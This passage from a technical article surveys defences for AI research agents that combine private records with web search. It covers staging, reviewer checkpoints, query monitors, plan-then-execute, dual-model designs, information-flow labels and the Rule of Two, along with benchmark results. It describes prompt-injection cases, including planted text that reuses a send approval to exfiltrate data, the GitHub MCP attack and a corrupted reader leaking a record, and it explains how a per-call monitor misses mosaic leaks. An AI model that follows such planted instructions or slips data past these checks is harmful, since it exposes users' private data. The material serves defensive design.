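Arora and colleagues also give two similar questions that require the agent to use its sources in different orders. If an employee asks which of a competitor's new products most resemble the company's own unannounced ones, the agent can collect the competitor's releases from the web and then compare them with internal documents. If the employee asks instead whether any company has ever released a product like the one they are designing, the agent has to read the design before it knows what to search for. It then reveals details of the design to the search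 provider through its queries.

The competitor question can be split between the two stages because it names a small public set to compare against. When a question doesn't name one, a developer can sometimes create it. Suppose Acme Corp's customer record names the payroll software it wants to replace, here called ExamplePay. The web stage could collect complaints about all ten leading payroll products, and the private stage would use only the part about ExamplePay. This takes about ten times as much research, but the queries reveal nothing about the record, as long as whoever lists the ten products hasn't read it. The method works when the private fact is one of a few known possibilities, so it wouldn't work for a secret product design.

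Arora and colleagues found it hard to predict from a question's wording alone whether it will split into separate stages, because many questions describe the thing they depend on without naming it. An agent may therefore discover only in the private stage that it needs another web search.

### A checkpoint between private findings and the web

When a task needs both private data and the web, the private stage can write down the question it needs answered and stop. If the question passes a check, a new web stage with an empty context researches it and sends a report back to the private stage. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement as future work, in which an agent handling sensitive data opens a separate session with a different agent for public lookups.

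The new web stage receives only the question that passed the check, so its queries can't reveal anything more about the private data. For example, "What do customers complain about in ExamplePay?" reveals fairly little to the search provider. Adding that Acme Corp wants to leave ExamplePay would reveal the customer's plans. The check could be a person, a fixed format or a second model.

A human reviewer can notice that a question names Acme Corp and delete the name. This works for a few questions per report, but not for every search in a run that makes hundreds. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent prompts start approving them without careful thought. Approving one question for a whole web stage takes far fewer decisions than approving each search. The reviewer should also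 see earlier questions about the same customer, since several questions that are harmless individually can together cause a mosaic leak.

What the person approves also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models an email agent whose user approves each use of the send tool but not the text of the message. Just after the user approves a reply, a planted instruction makes the model use that approval to send private data instead. Approving the exact text prevents this, apart from a small leak to an attacker who can time the agent's messages. A research agent's reviewer should likewise approve the exact wording of the question, not just the use of web search.

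If questions must follow a fixed format, no reviewer is needed. For example, software could accept only "complaints about" followed by one of 50 payroll products from a list drawn up in advance, which would leave no room for an email address or a budget. Each question could still reveal up to log₂ 50 (about 5.6) bits of information, and the choice of product may itself be what the customer wants to keep private. The format also works only for questions that the developer foresaw.

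The remaining option is to have a second model check each outgoing call, as OpenAI's sample monitor does. Its instructions are to block a call only if the call is an attempt to alter the model's behaviour, leak hidden context or exfiltrate data. A search for Acme Corp and ExamplePay complaints is arguably none of these, since the agent is only carrying out its task. The monitor could therefore follow its instructions perfectly and still let an accidental leak through.

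The judge receives only one call at a time, so it can miss mosaic leaks. To catch them, a developer might also give it the earlier queries and the private record, but text planted in the record could then mislead the judge as well as the agent. Software that removes names sharply reduced leakage in MosaicLeaks and would be easy to add before any of these checks.

### Fixing the plan before reading outside text

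Several designs keep the whole task in one run and divide the work inside it. Suppose the salesperson asks the agent to read Acme Corp's record, search the web for complaints about its payroll software and write a briefing.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a "plan-then-execute" design. The model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text:

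1. Fetch Acme Corp's record.
2. Search for complaints about the payroll software named in the record.
3. Open the first three results.
4. Write the briefing.

Ordinary software restricts the agent to this list. If a page opened in step 3 contains an instruction to search for the customer's details, the agent can't follow it because the list includes no further searches, but the page can still introduce errors into the briefing.

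The plan fixes which tools the agent calls but not everything it sends through them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of that email, though not its recipient. In the sales example, an outsider who filled in part of Acme Corp's record through an enquiry form could influence the search in step 2, because the model writes the query after reading the record.

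This design also makes a research agent much less useful. If one of the pages mentions a recent outage at ExamplePay, the agent can't look into it.

### Two models, one of which never sees the text

In 2023 Willison proposed a design with two models, usually called the dual LLM pattern. One model, the planner, has tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a second model, the reader, that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's results under names that the planner can use without seeing the contents.

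1. The planner fetches the record, which the software stores as RECORD.
2. The planner asks the reader which payroll product RECORD mentions. The software stores the answer as PRODUCT.
3. The planner requests a search for "complaints about PRODUCT". The software fills in the product's name, runs the search and stores the pages it finds as PAGES.
4. The planner asks the reader to summarise PAGES, and the software shows the summary to the salesperson.

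The attacker's web page reaches only the reader, which cannot search or open an address. Planted text in the record is more dangerous, because in step 2 it could make the reader return the entire record as the "product", and the software would then send the record to the search provider. Dongol's model of the design accounts for this problem, since a corrupted answer can contain anything the reader received with the question. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the reader only the relevant field of the record and accepting only names from a list of products.

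Even without an attacker, step 3 reveals to the search provider which product the seller is interested in. A fixed plan and a separate reader both protect the choice of tool calls, but neither checks whether the recipient of a call is allowed to receive the data in it.

### Labels that decide which call goes ahead

Information-flow control adds that check. Software outside the model labels each piece of data and blocks any call that the labels forbid. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes between confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from people who aren't allowed to see it, and integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy input.

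CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds such checks to the dual-model design. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, much like the four steps above. As the program runs, the software tracks where each value came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL then checks each tool call against the origin of its data. PRODUCT comes from a customer record, so a rule that keeps customer data from the search provider would block step 3, regardless of what either model concluded. The same paper notes that some features of Python make strong guarantees difficult, and proposes a simpler language built for security.

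FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), lets the model choose each tool call as it goes. The system labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the model derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. For instance, a summary of a trusted customer record and an untrusted web page is untrusted, and only people who may read the record may receive it.

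FIDES can enforce two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the call goes ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- **Permitted flow:** the call goes ahead only if everyone who receives the data is allowed to read it.

Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, allow a call to a tool that sends data out if the call satisfies either rule. They reason that if no outsider influenced the call, the user presumably wanted the data sent. A stricter developer could enforce permitted flow on every such call. The table applies both policies to the sales agent, assuming that only the company's staff can write to the record and that the search provider may not see private data.

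| Call | Label | Either rule is enough | Permitted flow always required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Acme Corp before opening the record | Trusted, public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search for a company named on a web page before opening the record | Untrusted, public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search for complaints about the product named in the record, before reading any web page | Trusted, private | Allowed | Blocked |
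| Search for the customer's details because a web page asked for it | Untrusted, private | Blocked | Blocked |
| Search for an outage mentioned on a web page, after opening the record | Untrusted, private | Blocked | Blocked |
| Show the briefing to the salesperson | Untrusted, private | Allowed | Allowed |

The one search that staging can't do is for the product named in the record. The lenient policy allows that search and still blocks the theft attempted through the web page. However, it doesn't prevent accidental leaks of the kind MosaicLeaks measures, because these happen without any outside influence. The strict policy keeps the private fact from being sent out, so the salesperson's question goes unanswered. Labels can't remove this conflict, but they can narrow it to a single value, such as a product name, that a person could decide to release.

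The search about the outage shows a different problem, false alarms. The search may be harmless, but the software can't determine whether the model chose it because of the outage or because of a planted instruction. FIDES reduces such false alarms by storing untrusted results in variables whose contents the planner can't read, as in the dual-model design, so the planner's own context stays trusted.

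The planner may also request a yes-or-no answer from the reader, such as whether the pages mention an outage in the past year. A developer can let the planner act on that answer because a single bit cannot contain an instruction, although an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

FIDES controls what goes into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from the agent making it. If the agent searches for payroll software only when a record mentions a planned change, the search itself reveals the plan. Costa and colleagues considered preventing this too, but decided it would be too restrictive because the agent could essentially never use a public-facing tool after one that might read secrets.

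### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With no rules in force, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. An agent that first discarded the tools it didn't expect to need cut this to 20. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against any of the agents, including the ordinary one.

This zero depends on the labels being right, not on the wording of the attacks, since persuasive text can't change a label. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever an AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the test. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear. The researchers also did not count attacks that only altered a text without changing the agent's actions or breaking a confidentiality rule.

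The rules made the agents less useful even without an attack. The last three columns of the table give the share of tasks each agent completed. In a "data-dependent" task, the agent has to read a result before it can choose its next call.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent without rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
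| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking and Slack, where many tasks are data-dependent, FIDES with rules scored about 46 percentage points below the ordinary agent without rules. In the workplace tasks it scored 16 points below. The rules account for only part of this gap. Turning them on lowered FIDES's score by 12.5 points in banking, 16.2 in Slack and 4.5 in the workplace tasks, and the rest of the gap came from hiding untrusted results from the planner. FIDES did poorly in travel partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the stored names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. When both agents followed the same rules, FIDES averaged 8 points higher than the ordinary agent across the four environments with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1.

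Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES, because in practice a person would need to approve the unprotected agent's risky actions. They counted those approvals and found that, with the o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the model which rules apply, so that it can plan around them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without help, and the number of approvals across all completed tasks fell from about 48 to about 17.

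Prudentia also did well on WASP, a test of agents that operate websites. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. However, the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading any untrusted text, and research is much harder to do that way.

Prudentia lets the user vouch for untrusted data once instead of approving each call that depends on it. If an email lists ten tasks, one decision covers all ten. Prudentia has no equivalent for releasing private data. This was a deliberate design choice, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Under a strict secrecy policy, an agent that needed ten searches based on Acme Corp's record would still need ten approvals.

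Another system, *APPA* (2026), completed 64.2% to 91% of its tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Its tests combined a public benchmark with simulated company work, so these percentages are not comparable with those from AgentDojo. None of these experiments measured how well an agent with labels answers long research questions that mix web and private sources.

### Staging as the coarsest kind of labelling

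Web-first staging enforces the restriction that Costa and colleagues rejected, which is that an agent can make no public-facing call after a private read. A staged workflow is information-flow control with one secrecy label for each run. It treats everything in the web stage as public and everything in the private stage as secret, even a sentence that came from Wikipedia. Arora and colleagues took their public-first rule from the Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s, which government agencies used to keep classified information from people without clearance.

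Ntousakis's system, SAMOS, is slightly finer-grained. It labels each tool by the secrecy of what it reads and writes, and a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers tracks the session. In a known attack on GitHub's MCP server, text planted in a public project tells the agent to copy private information into that project. According to Ntousakis, the gateway would stop this by blocking the session from opening the private information once it has read the public text. Someone has to label every tool by hand, but this is less work than labelling every value, as FIDES and CaMeL require.

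Dongol gives a machine-checked proof of a related result about removing tools partway through a run. Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted content, the software permanently removes every tool that planted text could make the agent misuse. The agent then leaks only what it would also leak if planted text had no effect on its model. Removing the tools only just before the agent opens a secret record is too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

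The theorem does not cover a typical research agent. It requires a plan fixed in advance, allows only one tool call per planted instruction, and excludes a search engine run by the attacker, who could choose the results after seeing private data in the query. Its definition of a leak also excludes any disclosure made by the plan itself, such as the ExamplePay search.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

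- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in a single session should not work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. Property C is broader than the external communication in Willison's trifecta because it also covers harmful actions such as deleting files.

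Staging is one way to follow the rule. The web stage has A and C, and the private stage has A and B. Meta gives almost the same example, in which an agent starts with internet access and then makes a "one-way switch" to internal systems with external communication disabled. Meta allows this switch within a single session, whereas OpenAI's version makes a new call to the model. A single session keeps everything the agent has read, including any planted text that a short hand-off might have left out. The private data is safe from theft in both versions as long as the routes out stay closed, but a fresh context gives an attacker less material for distorting the report.

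The security company Evoke Security (2025) objects that relying on human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta partly concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and describes the rule as a supplement to other precautions.

The rule has a more serious gap for research agents. An agent that reads private records and searches the web only through a fully trusted index has private data access (B) and external communication (C), but not untrusted input (A). It satisfies the rule, yet its queries can reveal private facts without any attack. Meta's own example of a travel assistant, which searches the web and knows the user's private details, raises a similar problem. Meta limits C by requiring confirmation of bookings and restricting which web addresses the assistant opens, but the search queries still go to an outside company.

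### Choosing between the options

The guarantees in the table depend on developers setting up each design correctly. The effort column is an estimate based on what each design requires, since none of the papers measures effort.

| Option | Guarantee | Lost function | Engineering effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | Web queries reveal no more about private data than the web task does | Searches based on private findings | Low: two tool lists and a hand-off |
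| Staging with a wider web stage | Same as staging | None if the private fact is one of a few known options, but more searches | Low |
| Staging with approved follow-up questions | Follow-up queries reveal no more than the approved text | Speed, and any question the reviewer refuses | Moderate: a pause and a review screen |
| Model that judges each query | None | Searches it blocks by mistake | Low |
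| Fixed plan | Planted text cannot add a tool call | Following up on what a page says | Moderate |
| Dual-model design | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Much of the same, plus tasks where the planner mishandles stored names | High |
| Labels, either rule enough | Planted text cannot put private data into a query | Many data-dependent tasks | High: labels and rules for every tool |
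| Labels, permitted flow always required | No private data goes directly into a query | Also searches based on private findings, unless someone releases the fact | High |

For a company whose agents only write reports, staging with approved follow-up questions is probably the best place to start. It handles the occasional question that can't be split between the stages, and a reviewer can understand exactly what is about to leave the company. Labels are more worthwhile when the agent must also send emails or change records, because a private stage with no way to communicate can't do either. If most questions depend on private findings, approvals will soon become a burden, and storing a copy of the web on the company's own servers may be cheaper than reviewing every follow-up question.
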